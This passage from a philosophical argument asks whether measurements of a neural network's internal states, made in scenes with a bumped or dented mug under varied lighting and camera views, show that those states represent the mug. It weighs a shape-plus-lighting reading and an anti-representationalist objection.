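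One can also doubt that any of these results could determine what a state represents. The left edge looks bright from behind exactly when a bump is lit from the left or a dent is lit from the right. A defender of the whole-shape reading could therefore say that the component represents this combination of shape and lighting, which the network has worked out in advance. Step two cannot refute this reply, because the two descriptions give the same accuracy conditions in all four scenes, but it can show that the network stores the combination separately and uses it.

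This reply works less well against step three, because what a flipping camera would record differs from how the mug looks from behind. Someone who rejects internal representations, as Myin and colleagues do, could still accept every measurement and describe the network as attuned to the mug and the camera. They would then have to explain why, after the swap in step one, the network draws a bump on the back of a dented mug even though its camera has just been there. That error is hard to describe without saying that the network's state was wrong about the mug.
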